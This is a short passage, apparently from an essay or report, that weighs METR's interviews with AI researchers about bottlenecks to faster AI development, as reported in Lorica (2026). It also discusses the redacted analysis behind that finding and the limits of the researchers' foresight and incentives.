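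Researchers' views are more useful on what is slowing them down now. METR's interviews are the most direct inquiry into bottlenecks among the sources here, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. The people METR interviewed know the work better than anyone outside, though they work for a company whose value depends on that work continuing. They would probably notice a shortage of chips or data coming within a year, but they would have much less warning of a limit that applies only to models several generations beyond their own.
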